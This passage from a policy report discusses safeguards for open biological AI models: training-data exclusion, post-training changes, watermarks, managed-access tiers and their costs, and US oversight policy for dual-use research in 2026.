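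The exclusion also removed knowledge with harmless uses. The human-virus proteins in the Evo 2 test included the shell of an adeno-associated virus, which gene therapists use to deliver genes, and a coronavirus enzyme that antiviral drugs can target. *The time window before biological AI spreads* describes the missing viruses as those able to infect human cells, but the developers left out viruses of all eukaryotes, so the model is also less useful for protecting wheat or cattle from viruses. They kept viruses that infect bacteria, and researchers have since used Evo 2 to design working ones.

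If a public database already has reliable labels, a small team with someone who knows virus taxonomy can probably filter the data in days. Measuring the effect of the exclusion can take far more resources, because the clearest method is to train the model twice, with and without the excluded data. Evo's training took 64 processors for two weeks and then 128 older ones for another two, or nearly 2,700 processor-days. A group whose model trains in a day on one processor could run the comparison over a weekend.

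The invented university group could not build its model without data on the cold virus, because the model's purpose is to predict that virus's mutations. The group could leave out measurements from the virus's more dangerous relatives, if it had planned to use any. Excluding virus data suits a broad model whose users mostly work on other things, but it is of little use for the specialised pathogen models that come closest to a misuse scenario.

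Later work, including tests by Wei and colleagues, found that people can partly recover capabilities that a developer excluded. Wei and colleagues concluded that developers shouldn't rely on filtering alone. Rivera recommends filtering where appropriate, but not as the main protection.

Excluding virus data might also become less effective without anyone altering the model. Living things share ancestors, and Aharony asks how much viral biology a model that has never seen a virus could infer from its other training data. If it could infer a lot, restricting virus data may achieve little. Evo 2 was trained on all the main branches of life and still did badly on human viruses, which is some reassurance about models of its size and design, but not about later ones.

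### Changing the model after training

About 11 of the 17 biological models with safeguards in Epoch AI's survey use safeguards added after training, while about six use data filtering. Since a protein model can't refuse a request as a chatbot can, its developer has to change which inputs it responds to or what it produces. ESM3 accepts keywords that describe a protein's function, and Rivera reports that the developers of ESM3-open removed its ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins. Unlike data exclusion, which limits what a model learns, this change limits what a user can ask for.

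Suppressing a model's hazardous capabilities costs much less than training a new model, and a group that fine-tunes models already has the software. The group still has to decide what to suppress, which takes some of the biosecurity knowledge that small labs lack, and then check that the model's useful functions still work.

There is little reason to expect changes made to a protein model as a safeguard to last. Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight language models and found that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". The team did not test protein models, whose safeguards work differently, so the result doesn't apply to them directly. But nobody has shown that changes to a protein model are harder to reverse.

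People can also remove a safeguard by accident. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training through ordinary fine-tuning, and standard tests often missed the change. This matters because about one model in five in the field is a fine-tune of another. The volunteers who build on the university group's weights could undo its safeguard without knowing it was there.

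### Watermarks in designed sequences

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output that someone with the right software can detect. Most amino acids can be encoded by several three-letter DNA sequences, so a program can embed a watermark in DNA by choosing among them according to a secret rule, without changing the protein. Protein sequences leave less room for a watermark because replacing an amino acid may stop the protein from working.

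A watermark could help an investigator trace a sequence to a model, or alert a DNA synthesis company to an order that needs a closer look, but it does not prevent misuse by itself. A company that provides its model through an API could give each customer a different watermark. But everyone who downloads an open model gets the same file, so its watermark would identify only the model, not the user.

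The developer must build the marking system, confirm in the laboratory that marked designs still work, and keep the detector and its secret rule available for years. A group whose grant has ended can't keep them available. Marking done by software released with the weights works only if the user cooperates, and a mark trained into the weights may not survive later changes to the model. Marking wouldn't help with the university group's model anyway, because it returns scores rather than designed sequences.

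Epoch AI's summary of the safeguards that biological developers use does not include watermarks. A regulator would have little basis for assuming that watermarks work in open biological models, and for now they are better treated as a research project than as a safeguard labs could be required to add.

### Models that resist alteration

A more ambitious idea is to make the weights themselves hard to change for harmful purposes. Researchers train the model so that later attempts to add a dangerous ability either fail or make the model useless. If this worked, it would protect the other safeguards, since most of their weaknesses arise because users can alter the model.

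Making a model resist alteration would be the most expensive option for a small team. The developer would need to pay for extra training and then have skilled outsiders try hard to defeat the result, because the developer's own tests would be weak evidence that the resistance works. The method might also interfere with harmless fine-tuning. A version of ESM-2 that resisted alteration in general would have been useless to the many scientists who have fine-tuned it. The developer would have to block only the few harmful kinds of change, which requires knowing in advance what they look like.

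Guerra called tamper-resistant safeguards the ideal in October 2026, but said it was unclear whether researchers would ever achieve them. Epoch AI also warns that there may be technical limits to how far anyone can secure open weights. Aharony lists hardening as one additional barrier for researchers to study. It seems right to treat hardening as a research topic, and a law that required it today would amount to a ban on open release.

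### What a duty to add safeguards can require

Developers of an open model must meet this duty before the weights go online. If a regulator finds the safeguard inadequate a month later, it can order the lab to improve its next model, but the lab cannot fix the copies that other people hold. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models acknowledges that monitoring is difficult after an open release, and encourages developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model.

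A safeguard that meets the deadline doesn't prevent misuse, but it makes misuse slower and more expensive, and the delay has some value. Guerra argues for friction at every stage of an attack, including access to materials, detection and response, because no single measure will stop everyone. She thinks model safeguards might stop someone working alone but would not slow a state with a weapons programme.

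The delay may also be short. AI agents are making biological software easier to use, so a lack of technical skill will hold back fewer people. And if one capable person removes a safeguard and posts the altered weights, others can use them without repeating the work.

The remaining safeguard is the decision whether to release the weights at all. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers of advanced general-purpose models publish weights only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be managed, and otherwise choose a more limited form of release. Applied to biology, this rule would allow the immediate release of most models, since most pose little risk. A few would be available only through a hosted interface or kept within the lab that made them.

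A lab can also delay release without ruling it out. *The time window before biological AI spreads* recommends writing down at the start what caused the delay, what evidence would end it and who decides. The delay might end, for example, when an audit is finished or when DNA makers have updated their screening. A doctoral student can plan around a condition like that more easily than around an open-ended review.

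Keeping the weights private also protects a model only until someone rebuilds it. When Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 without its code, a group of scientists complained in an open letter that others would waste time and money reproducing it. Another team had already rebuilt AlphaFold 2 as OpenFold. Rebuilding such a model takes a skilled team and a lot of computing, so withholding it probably delays others for longer than a removable safeguard would. The university group's model is much easier to copy. If the group publishes its training data and code, someone could recreate the weights in days, so withholding them would achieve almost nothing.

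### The developers' reply

Many developers object that excluding viral data from training harms the research that protects people from viruses. Aharony cites a model, trained only on sequences from before 2020, that predicted 66% of the common mutations that later appeared in the part of the COVID-19 virus that attaches to human cells. Another model helped researchers improve antibodies by up to 37-fold against variants that had escaped them. Models that had learned nothing about viruses would probably have helped vaccine designers much less. Rivera adds that data restrictions affect laboratories unevenly, because wealthy ones can collect their own data or negotiate special access.

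They also say that most models need no safeguard. By April 2025, 186 people had signed a set of commitments on the responsible use of AI in protein design. At a workshop that January on putting the commitments into practice, several protein designers argued that a design on a computer is not itself a hazard, because someone has to make it and finding one that works can mean testing many candidates. Rivera accepts that this is true today but expects better models to reduce the amount of testing.

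Both objections are convincing against a duty that covers every biological model. Nobody gains if the maker of a detergent enzyme has to filter out viral data that its model would never have used. The objections are weaker against a duty limited to models that a rough filter has already picked out. For those models, the vaccine argument supports restricting access, which its supporters may not like. If a model is valuable because of what it has learned about a dangerous virus, and removing that information would ruin it, no safeguard inside the weights can block an attacker without also blocking a vaccine designer. The lab can only do that by controlling who uses the model.

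Critics of weak safeguards worry that a lab could remove a few hundred sequences, report that it had filtered its data and post the weights, satisfying the duty without making the model noticeably safer. This might even do harm if a lab releases weights it would otherwise have kept private because it believes a token exclusion has made them safe. There is no evidence on how often this happens, but a duty that requires only that a safeguard exist encourages it. Epoch AI warns against treating a documented safeguard as proof that a model can't cause harm. It also removes the details of safeguards from the public version of its database, which is sensible but leaves most readers unable to judge the safeguards.

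A better duty would require the developer to measure the safeguard's effect. The developer would state in general terms what it had left out or changed, and give a reviewer the model's scores on virus-related tasks with and without the safeguard, or compare its scores with those of a similar unfiltered model. It would also tell the reviewer whether anyone competent had tested how long the safeguard lasts, but the details would stay private. Evo 2's developers voluntarily reported most of this, but gave only a warning about durability. The university group could run the comparison in a few days because its model is small. If the specialist still thinks the model is too capable, the group will have to withhold the weights and find another way for vaccine researchers to use it.

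## Controlling access when the developer is a small lab

A lab that withholds its weights can still let vaccine researchers use its model through managed access, which means admitting only users who meet stated criteria. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already vet people who want to use their most advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). These firms have staff to read the applications and servers to run the models. A university group would have to find both and keep them for as long as anyone wants to use its model.

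### Who gets the weights and who gets an API

Carter and Butchello designed their framework for NTI around two decisions. The developer first assigns its model one of the four risk levels, then decides whether to hand over the full model (code, training data and weights) or only answer queries through an API. How much a user has to prove depends on both decisions.

| Risk level | Full model | API only |
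|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Identified users who also have a reason to use the tool | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation |
| 4, high | Identified users who also have a specific project that needs the tool | Identified users who also have a reason to use the tool |

Choosing an API lowers the requirement by one step at levels 2 to 4, because the developer keeps control of the model.

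To identify a user, the developer checks an email address or phone number, usually with software, and looks for a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such tools. A university email address may be enough. If the developer doesn't know the institution, it looks for a website or other public information. If the user must also have a reason for access, they give stronger proof of identity, through a call or a government document, and show that they belong to the scientific community through publications, conference talks or a relevant employer. If access is for a specific project, the developer also looks at grant documents or evidence that the institution supports the work, or contacts a colleague who knows about it.

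A published virologist could pass every check in the "reason to use the tool" tier without explaining what they would use the model for. The checks would keep out most impostors, but not a qualified scientist with bad intentions, and the scientists Anthropic blocked in September might well have passed them. Carter and Butchello adapted the checks from those DNA makers run on customers, but DNA makers often require more for risky orders, including approval from the institution's biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello accept less because a model supplies only information.

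Monitoring can catch some people who pass the access checks. Several of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed said that even a simple count of each user's queries could reveal unusual behaviour. The host of a general protein model could also flag any request about a dangerous pathogen. That flag wouldn't help the hypothetical university group, since every query to its model concerns a virus.

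A developer can't monitor users who download the full model. At levels 3 and 4, Carter and Butchello would have these users accept a licence that forbids further sharing, preferably by signing it and not just clicking. The developer then has to trust the users to keep their promise. It is safer to let approved users work with the weights on a protected server that blocks downloads, but someone has to run it.

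### What slowed the small organisations

Carter and Butchello studied six unnamed organisations that had managed access to biological tools or data, or were considering doing so. One was a small international organisation with a tool and datasets for testing whether DNA makers' screening catches AI-designed sequences. It wanted to publish the work, but the same material could help someone evade the screening. It was considering tiers of access based on a user's identity, links to the life sciences and stated reason for wanting the material. Its staff had already spent time on the plan and expected to spend more on each applicant. It also expected legal fees for user agreements and export-control questions, and had no guidance on how strict its checks should be for a given risk.

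A small foundation that shares datasets for training biological models had the simpler aim of letting the scientists who supplied the data publish first. It still spent significant time and money on lawyers because no single licence suited all its contributors, and it continues to pay for hosting. It has not yet needed a formal way to vet users because it has dealt mostly with people it already knew. A university lab could cheaply limit access to people it knows, but this would exclude every scientist it hasn't met.

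Two American national laboratories had no such trouble with money, computing or contracts. One plans to share its generative design models for biodefence with vetted collaborators. It also lets outsiders use its systems that combine AI with experiments, but only on site and under supervision. The other reserves its detailed epidemic model for federal agencies. Its staff run the scenarios that agencies request and brief them on the results. The government sponsor had told the laboratory to restrict the model, and the staff thought the decision would have been much harder without that instruction.

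The university group could adopt the national laboratory's practice of running its model for other people. Vaccine researchers would send their sequences, and the group would return scores. This needs no public API and would work for a few requests a month. The laboratory's service became a bottleneck because its model takes extensive computing, whereas the group's model runs on one processor.

The other two organisations were an international vaccine collaboration and a funder that also develops models. The collaboration struggled mainly with export controls, legal liability and setting rules that would work across many countries. The funder was writing its own licence and training materials, and also lacked guidance on matching safeguards to risks. More money would not have solved the lack of guidance, but one organisation could write a standard licence for everyone to save each small lab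 a legal bill.

### What a year of access control might cost

Carter and Butchello put no figures on these costs, but a rough budget, based on assumptions rather than supplier quotes, can show which matter most. It assumes that a full-time post is 1,750 hours a year, staff cost $50 an hour, and a suitable graphics processor rents for $2 an hour. It also assumes that the lab spends five hours a week on upkeep and monitoring and pays a lawyer $10,000 in the first year.

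| Cost in the first year | 2,000 requests, 20 minutes each | 2,000 requests, 1 hour each | 100 requests, 1 hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking users | $33,000 | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| One processor, running all year | $17,500 | $17,500 | $17,500 |
| Upkeep and monitoring | $13,000 | $13,000 | $13,000 |
| Legal fees | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total, rounded | $74,000 | $141,000 | $46,000 |

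At 20 minutes each, 2,000 access requests take about 670 hours, or more than a third of a full-time employee's year. An average of 20 minutes might be enough to check affiliations, including a few awkward cases. Holding a video call and reviewing grant documents could easily take an hour per request, and 2,000 hours is more than one person works in a year.

In the EBRC white paper, Rivera treats cost as the biggest barrier for academics and starts with the cost of servers. That is probably the right place to start for a model too large to run on one processor, but for a small, popular model, checking users would cost more than running the model.

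A model of one cold virus's surface protein is more likely to attract 100 requests than 2,000. Checking 100 users takes less than three weeks of work, but about $40,000 of the total cost remains however few people apply. The group could save most of the processor cost by running the model only when someone needs it. It would still need someone to maintain the software and answer applicants, and a small project can't easily hire someone for a fifth of full-time hours.

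At level 2, the developer can offer the weights for download, which requires checking users but almost no computing, or offer an API, which requires it to supply the computing but not to check users. A group with free computing time on a university cluster and no administrator to handle checks should prefer the API.

### The startup and the group whose grant has ended

The hypothetical startup already runs an API, and its customers have accounts, contracts and invoices. A drug company that has signed a contract has already given the startup most of the information needed to identify it. Even if each check took an hour, the startup could check all eight of its customers in a day. It can also include the cost in its prices, although one participant in NTI's project asked for free or cheap access for every legitimate user.

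If a startup fails, someone may buy its model weights, and the buyer may not keep the startup's checks on who can use the model. A regulator could attach the access conditions to the model, so that they bind whoever acquires it.

A university group that controls access to its model by hosting it must pay for cloud computing every year, and these costs begin after the grant has closed and can no longer cover them. Posting the weights on a public site is less safe, but it is free and keeps the model available for years.

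The group could offer access for a year and then switch the API off. That would be safe, but other scientists could no longer check the paper's results or build on the model. If the group expects this, it should arrange for someone else to take over the model while the student is still there to explain how it works.

At the upper levels, the volunteers might have to ask strangers for government identification while using pseudonyms themselves. They also have no organisation that could store the documents or sign a licence, so their only realistic way to manage access would be to give the model to an established host.

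### Whether current models need managed access

Rivera concluded in September 2025 that managed access was not yet the most appropriate control for biological design tools. He objected to the cost and to security experts' failure to define the threats clearly. Without clear definitions, nobody can say which tools need restrictions, who should manage access or who should receive it. He also thought tool developers were poorly placed to judge which applicants to trust.

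Rivera objected on scientific grounds that an API usually prevents users from fine-tuning a model or connecting it to their own software. It may also prevent reviewers from examining the model properly. He expected the restrictions to impede legitimate science more than they improved security, at least until someone defined the dangerous capabilities and found reliable ways to test for them.

NTI published its framework four months later. Rivera had already interviewed Carter and taken part in NTI's project. Carter and Butchello respond that open weights do not guarantee access, because someone who downloads a model still needs a computer that can run it and the skill to use it. An API can supply the computing and a simpler interface. Several of their interviewees pointed to Galaxy, a web platform for analysing biological data, which lets people use tools they could not set up themselves.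 Some APIs also let users fine-tune a model on their own data without seeing the weights, and a shared platform could spread the costs over many models.

The argument that an API widens access is convincing for laboratory biologists who don't write code, though it may become less so as AI agents get better at running downloaded tools for them. For researchers who build models, an API is a poor substitute for access to the weights. Even if it allowed fine-tuning, they could not publish the resulting weights for others to build on.

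Rivera and NTI disagree less about the most dangerous models than their conclusions imply. Carter and Butchello, writing for NTI, would leave level 1 models open and expect few models at the upper levels. Rivera says most current tools may not need managed access. But Rivera expects riskier tools in the near to medium term, and wants the Department of Energy's national laboratories to prepare to host them.

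The main dispute is about level 2, where Carter and Butchello place general models of protein or DNA sequences. They propose that users register before downloading the weights and share the model only with other identified users. Many of their interviewees thought registration a light burden. But Epoch counted 58 models built on ESM-2 alone. If ESM-2 had come with the sharing condition, the developers of all 58 might have had to pass it on, and one user who ignored it could have made the arrangement pointless.

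Rivera has the better case at level 2, since an email check adds little security and the condition would affect much ordinary science. NTI's case is stronger at level 4, where few researchers need a model trained on new measurements of dangerous pathogens and refusing everyone else does little damage to the field.

### The AlphaFold 3 dispute

Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024 with only pseudocode, an outline of how the program works, instead of its code. Other scientists could use the model through a web server, but at first they could make only ten submissions a day and choose from a fixed list of small molecules. Anyone designing a new drug would want to test molecules not on the list.

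According to Rivera, the scientists who warned of duplicated work also objected in their open letter to *Nature*'s editors that even the peer reviewers had no access to the code. They argued that nobody could evaluate the company's claims objectively under these limits.

The company loosened its terms that November. Carter and Butchello wrote in October 2025 that anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3 on the server, and that people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. Because these terms distinguish users by commercial status rather than by the risk they pose, the invented startup could not use the weights in its business, but a university scientist with bad intentions could get them.

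Other teams did build open models for much the same task. The laboratory software company Benchling hosts Chai-1, Protenix and a preview of OpenFold 3 for its customers, according to Instrument Business Outlook's *Benchling Launches Model Hub, Putting Scientific AI Models Inside the R&D Workflow*. The letter's signatories were therefore right that restrictions would lead to duplicated work.

The dispute shows how hard it is to restrict a model that thousands of scientists want. A specialised pathogen model has fewer potential users, so fewer teams would copy it, and a restriction might last longer. The university group would still have to withhold something that others can't easily replace, which could be the 300 laboratory measurements behind its model.

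The complaint about peer review is easier to address. A journal could require that its reviewers get full, confidential access to the code and weights, even if nobody else does. Carter and Butchello want shared platforms to offer this for models at every risk level. Reviewer access would not satisfy a scientist who wants to reproduce the work after publication, but that scientist could apply for access, and Carter and Butchello would count reproducing a result as a legitimate reason.

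Developers' choices about access can also change from one model to the next. Carter and Butchello cited ESM3, which has hosted and downloadable versions, as an example of tiered access. In May 2026 the research organisation Biohub released the fourth generation of ESM as open source (BioPharm International, 2026).

### What academics gain from open release

Even a free host might not persuade academics to restrict their models. Turner (2026), in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, praised NTI's framework but thought it neglected incentives. He works at the University of Virginia and serves on promotion and tenure committees. These committees reward publications, open code and open weights, and it took years to persuade them to value software at all. Most still would not count a managed-access release as a significant contribution. He added that labs would have to pay for hosting over many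 years, and he doubted that the recommendations would take hold in the academic labs that develop many of the newest models.

Turner's evidence is his own experience, but the incentive he describes is easy to see in the university group. Its postdoctoral researcher needs citations to get a permanent job, and every form a potential user must fill in makes them more likely to use and cite a rival's open model instead. This hurts the researcher's own career prospects, while the safety benefit goes to everyone.

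Most scientific journals and many funders also require authors to make data and tools openly available, according to Carter and Butchello. The laboratory with the restricted epidemic model found very few journals that would publish its results, and several organisations in the study had negotiated with publishers over what to release.

Journals can make exceptions to their sharing rules. Microsoft published its study of weaknesses in DNA screening in *Science* while limiting access to the riskiest data and tools. It worked with IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, on the tiers of access. Small labs have less bargaining power than Microsoft, so a written exception in the journal's policy would help them more than case-by-case negotiation. One participant in NTI's project suggested that journals create or support access platforms for the tools they publish.

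A lab can also release part of a model. Carter and Butchello point out that code alone may be enough for reviewers to judge a new method, and that code and training data together may be safe to publish if retraining costs too much for most people. Retraining the university group's model costs very little, so the group could publish the code and withhold its own measurements as well as the weights. This costs nothing to maintain, but many journals refuse this kind of partial release.

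### Researchers who fail the checks

Legitimacy checks favour people at famous universities. Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried about researchers at newer or poorer institutions, particularly in the Global South, who may do excellent work without an institutional email address or many publications. Some scientists may also be unwilling to identify themselves. One interviewee mentioned researchers who fear their interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

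The usual remedy is to have a person, not just software, consider unusual cases, but this takes time. Checking a virologist at Stanford might take five minutes, while checking one at a small public-health laboratory in a country where the university group knows nobody might take an hour. If the group is short of staff, it will be tempted to approve the easy applications and leave the others unanswered, even though the researchers it neglects may be the ones closest to the next outbreak.

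Shared vetting would reduce this burden. Rivera describes a "passport" system at All of Us, an American government research programme that holds people's genetic and medical data. A researcher's institution signs a contract taking responsibility for its users. Each user completes training, passes an examination and agrees to a code of conduct. They must describe every new project but apply for access only once.

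If developers of biological models accepted such a passport, a small lab would not have to vet unknown applicants itself. However, a researcher whose institution had not signed would be excluded from every participating model, whereas labs deciding separately might have reached different decisions. A shared system would therefore need a route for independent researchers and a way to appeal refusals.

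### Shared platforms in late 2026

A suitable host for the university group would accept a model developed elsewhere, check its users, monitor their queries and keep running it after the grant ends. No public platform clearly does all of this yet.

| Platform | Position in October 2026 | Use to the university group |
|---|---|---|
| NTI's demonstration platform | Planned, with no launch apparent | None yet |
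| CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine | In development | Possible later, for vaccine work |
| US American Science and Security Platform | Open to funded organisations | Computing, but no announced service for vetting outside users |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | Newly announced | Possible research partner, not an announced host |
| Commercial hosts | Operating | Available now, with checks that vary |

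When it released the framework, NTI said it would "explore the possibility" of building a platform with technical partners. A month later Yassif, a senior adviser there, said the next steps were clearer risk levels and a demonstration platform. Such a platform could show that the procedure works even if it had room for only a few models.

CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, has more detailed plans for its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, which will combine data, biological models and AI agents to speed up vaccine design. Users will face stricter checks for riskier capabilities. CEPI and the funder Sentinel Bio are writing the access rules before the system operates, according to CEPI's *Securing The Pandemic Preparedness Engine*. After a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026, Carter and Olsen wrote in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine* that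 technical development was "just beginning". Workshop participants wanted decisions about trusted users to take account of local circumstances, under representative and transparent governance.

Yassif cites CEPI's work as a sign of growing support for managed access. That support is less independent than it looks, because Carter co-wrote NTI's framework and also advises CEPI, and Sentinel Bio has backed both projects. The idea may still be right, but few organisations outside this circle have tested it on academic models.

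The American government has built much of the computing that Rivera asked for. Its Genesis Mission for AI in science is backed by more than $5 billion, and over 15 agencies will use a platform built by the Department of Energy, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The first round of funding gave 342 organisations access, including universities, as GovCIO Media's *More agencies join Genesis Mission to further AI enabled research* reported. That could help the university group train or run a model. The announcements do not describe a service that would let the group offer its model to vetted outside users, which is the part it can't afford. Carter and Butchello also heard that some foreign scientists might have difficulty using a platform run by the American government.

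Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. It is meant to use AI for research and defence against biological threats, and companies will give it access to their models. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme sponsors vetted developers who want to use the company's life-sciences model (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*). Both arrangements give selected scientists access to company models, but the university group needs somebody to host its own model.

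Commercial hosts are the nearest thing available now. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, lets developers require users to register and accept a licence before downloading a model. This could meet most of NTI's conditions for releasing a level 2 model, if someone checked affiliations. Companies such as Tamarind Bio and Neurosnap run biological tools for paying users through simple interfaces, which is closer to what a level 3 model needs. These companies did not build their services to prevent misuse, so the group would have to ask whether they identify users, watch for unusual queries and keep the weights private. A host may also drop a model that too few customers use.

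If a law required managed access today, the university group would have to persuade one of these companies to take its model, raise tens of thousands of dollars a year, or not release the model. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders offer free or cheap hosting to developers who follow suitable access procedures. To help the university group, that offer would have to continue after the research grant ends, and the group would need to know about it before promising a journal that the weights would be public.

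## Review by universities and research funders

The university group has an employer and a funder, and both already review other kinds of risky research. At an American university, an institutional review board has to approve most studies on human volunteers before they start, and a biologist who wants to modify a virus usually needs approval from an institutional biosafety committee. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, calls these committees and those that oversee animal research the "three foundational pillars" of institutional oversight in its *Request for Comment* (2026). The researcher fills in the forms, but the institution is accountable to the funder and can lose money if the researcher breaks the rules.

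A biological AI model could go through the same kind of review. The closest existing procedure is the US review of research on dangerous pathogens, which the government has rewritten since 2024. The current version exempts almost all purely computational work.

### What the American policy covers

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*, issued on 6 May 2024, combined several older policies. Category 1 covered dual-use research of concern on certain agents and toxins. Category 2 covered work that could be expected to create, transfer or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. A committee at the researcher's institution would weigh the risks and benefits and draft a plan to reduce the risks. A senior official at the funding agency would then decide whether to fund the work.

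Neither category covered computational research. In a separate section of voluntary guidance, however, the government encouraged institutions to oversee such research, whoever funded it, if it could produce a model "directly enabling the design" of an enhanced pathogen or of a new agent or toxin. The institution would decide whether the research should go ahead and, where appropriate, plan how to share the results and datasets. This one-paragraph passage describes something close to a review of a model before release.

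In its October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, the Biden administration also directed the National Science Foundation to bring universities and publishers together within 180 days to write voluntary standards for publishing computational biological models and datasets. Guidance on the risks of computational research was due within 540 days, according to a summary by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024). Both deadlines fell after President Biden left office.

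The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement and suspended federal funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function, meaning research that makes a biological agent more dangerous. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety practitioners judged the policy, describe it as quickly rescinded. *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, the official notice from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), states only that agencies would "revise or replace" it. The replacement took more than fourteen months.

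The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and still in force in December 2026, prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It defines this as research that could seriously harm society and that has one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or more resistant to treatment. If a project might produce one of these outcomes but is not certain to, an agency can still fund it after review by the institution and by a single government-wide independent body. The policy requires a judgement about consequences, whereas the older policies relied mainly on lists of pathogens.

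Under the White House's policy on high-risk life sciences, purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, is "not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern" (a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a risk). The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify a dangerous agent that came out of the computational work. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) interpreted this as a deliberate line between high-risk research and solely technological work. The White House will also convene a group of agencies to monitor developments at the intersection of AI and biology.

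The policy still requires an institution that receives federal life-science funds to check all its life-science research, including bioinformatics, against the definitions. The professor would still have to sign a form. But the definition of dangerous research requires work "with a biological agent", so she could truthfully answer that work on a model alone does not meet it, however capable the model was. The government has become much stricter about laboratory work, but the new text has no equivalent of the 2024 passage that encouraged universities to oversee such models.

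Much of the new system was still being set up late in 2026. The policy set deadlines of 18 October for the independent body, 17 November for agencies' guidance and 16 January 2027 for universities' committees. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from 28 July, extended the agency's existing pauses on projects until its own requirements were ready. On 17 November, the law firm Jones Day (2026) was still describing the July policy as the government's framework.

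It is also unclear which universities need a committee. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, points out that one section requires a committee only at institutions with potentially dangerous projects, while another requires one at any institution with federal life-science funding. A small college whose only biology project is an enzyme model might or might not have to find five reviewers.

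NIH is separately rewriting its biosafety rules and took comments on a draft until 19 October. According to NIH's table of changes (2026), the draft would extend the rules to all biohazards, but only for research "in laboratory settings". The university group's model would therefore fall outside those rules as well.

### How a review of a model could work

The July policy's procedure could be adapted to biological models without much invention.

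| Step | Pathogen research under the July 2026 policy | Possible version for a biological model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The lead researcher states in writing whether the project meets the definitions | The researcher states what pathogen data the model will learn from and what it will predict or design |
| Committee screening | At least five life-science experts without conflicts of interest make an initial analysis of risks and benefits | The same committee, with someone who trains models |
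| Mitigation plan | Changes to the experiments, cybersecurity, limits on access and sharing | Data to exclude, tests to run, who may hold the weights, who pays for hosting |
| Decision | The independent body advises, ideally within 90 days, and the agency decides on funding | Approval to start, then a decision on release once test results are in |
| Sanction | Possible loss of current grants and up to five years without federal life-science funds | The same, for a false statement or for releasing weights against the plan |

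Suppose the professor applies for a grant to build the cold-virus model. The form includes the rough filter's three questions, about pathogen data, pathogen properties and a very wide range of organisms. She answers yes to the first two. A colleague who is building a model of detergent enzymes answers no to all three and has no further questions to answer.

At this stage the committee only has to decide whether the project needs a plan, not whether the professor's model will be at level 2 or level 4. It could borrow a standard from the July policy, under which research has the potential for a harmful outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count. A virologist might well expect the model's ability to carry over to more dangerous relatives of the cold virus, so the committee asks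 for a plan.

In the plan, the professor agrees to run the week of tests before submitting the paper, names the result that would stop the release, and keeps the weights on a university server until then. While the budget can still change, she also asks for money to host the model after the project ends. The July policy already counts early notice to journals and restrictions on sharing as safeguards, so a funder wouldn't need a new kind of grant condition.

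Two years later the doctoral student has trained the model, and the committee sees its scores. The committee can approve full release, let the group publish the code without the weights, require a hosted version with user checks, or ask for a specialist's opinion. The July policy has no fixed review at this point. It relies on researchers to notice when an experiment has become more dangerous than planned, stop work and notify the funder, within 24 hours in the most serious cases. Laboratory workers may see a virus behaving differently, but a model's developers may see nothing unusual until they test for it. Models therefore need a scheduled review before release, as well as a commitment from researchers to watch for unexpected danger.

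If a postdoctoral researcher posts the weights early because a rival group is about to publish, the agency could treat this as a violation by the university. The university might lose grants, and Mondaq's law firm note *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* adds that false assurances could bring liability under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. These penalties would not retrieve the weights, but they would give the university a strong reason to watch the next release more closely.

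The current policy might already allow a funder to restrict a model if the same grant also paid for making altered viruses that the model had picked out, and reviewers judged this laboratory work potentially dangerous. Researchers have to consider informational risks, and the policy's definition of serious harm to society can include an information hazard, so reviewers could argue that the mitigation plan should restrict the model too. This is an inference from the policy's wording, and an agency's guidance could rule it out. A group could also avoid such a restriction by putting its modelling and laboratory work in separate grants.

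### What a university can do that a lab cannot

The main advantage of institutional review is that the institution still has a record after a model's developers may have moved on. The July policy requires committees to keep the records needed to show that they complied. A similar file on the model would contain the data statement, the test results and the reasons for the release decision.

Universities also already employ people to do this sort of work, such as reminding professors about overdue forms, checking contracts and restricting access to sensitive documents. Adding three questions about models to an existing grant form would cost little. Reviews would cost more, but only the few projects flagged by the answers would need one.

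Random audits would discourage false answers. The independent body may check up to 25% of the statements in which researchers say their work isn't dangerous. A similar check on models would be fairly easy, because the auditor could compare the researcher's answer with the training data described in the paper. Checking whether a committee had judged the hazard correctly would be harder.

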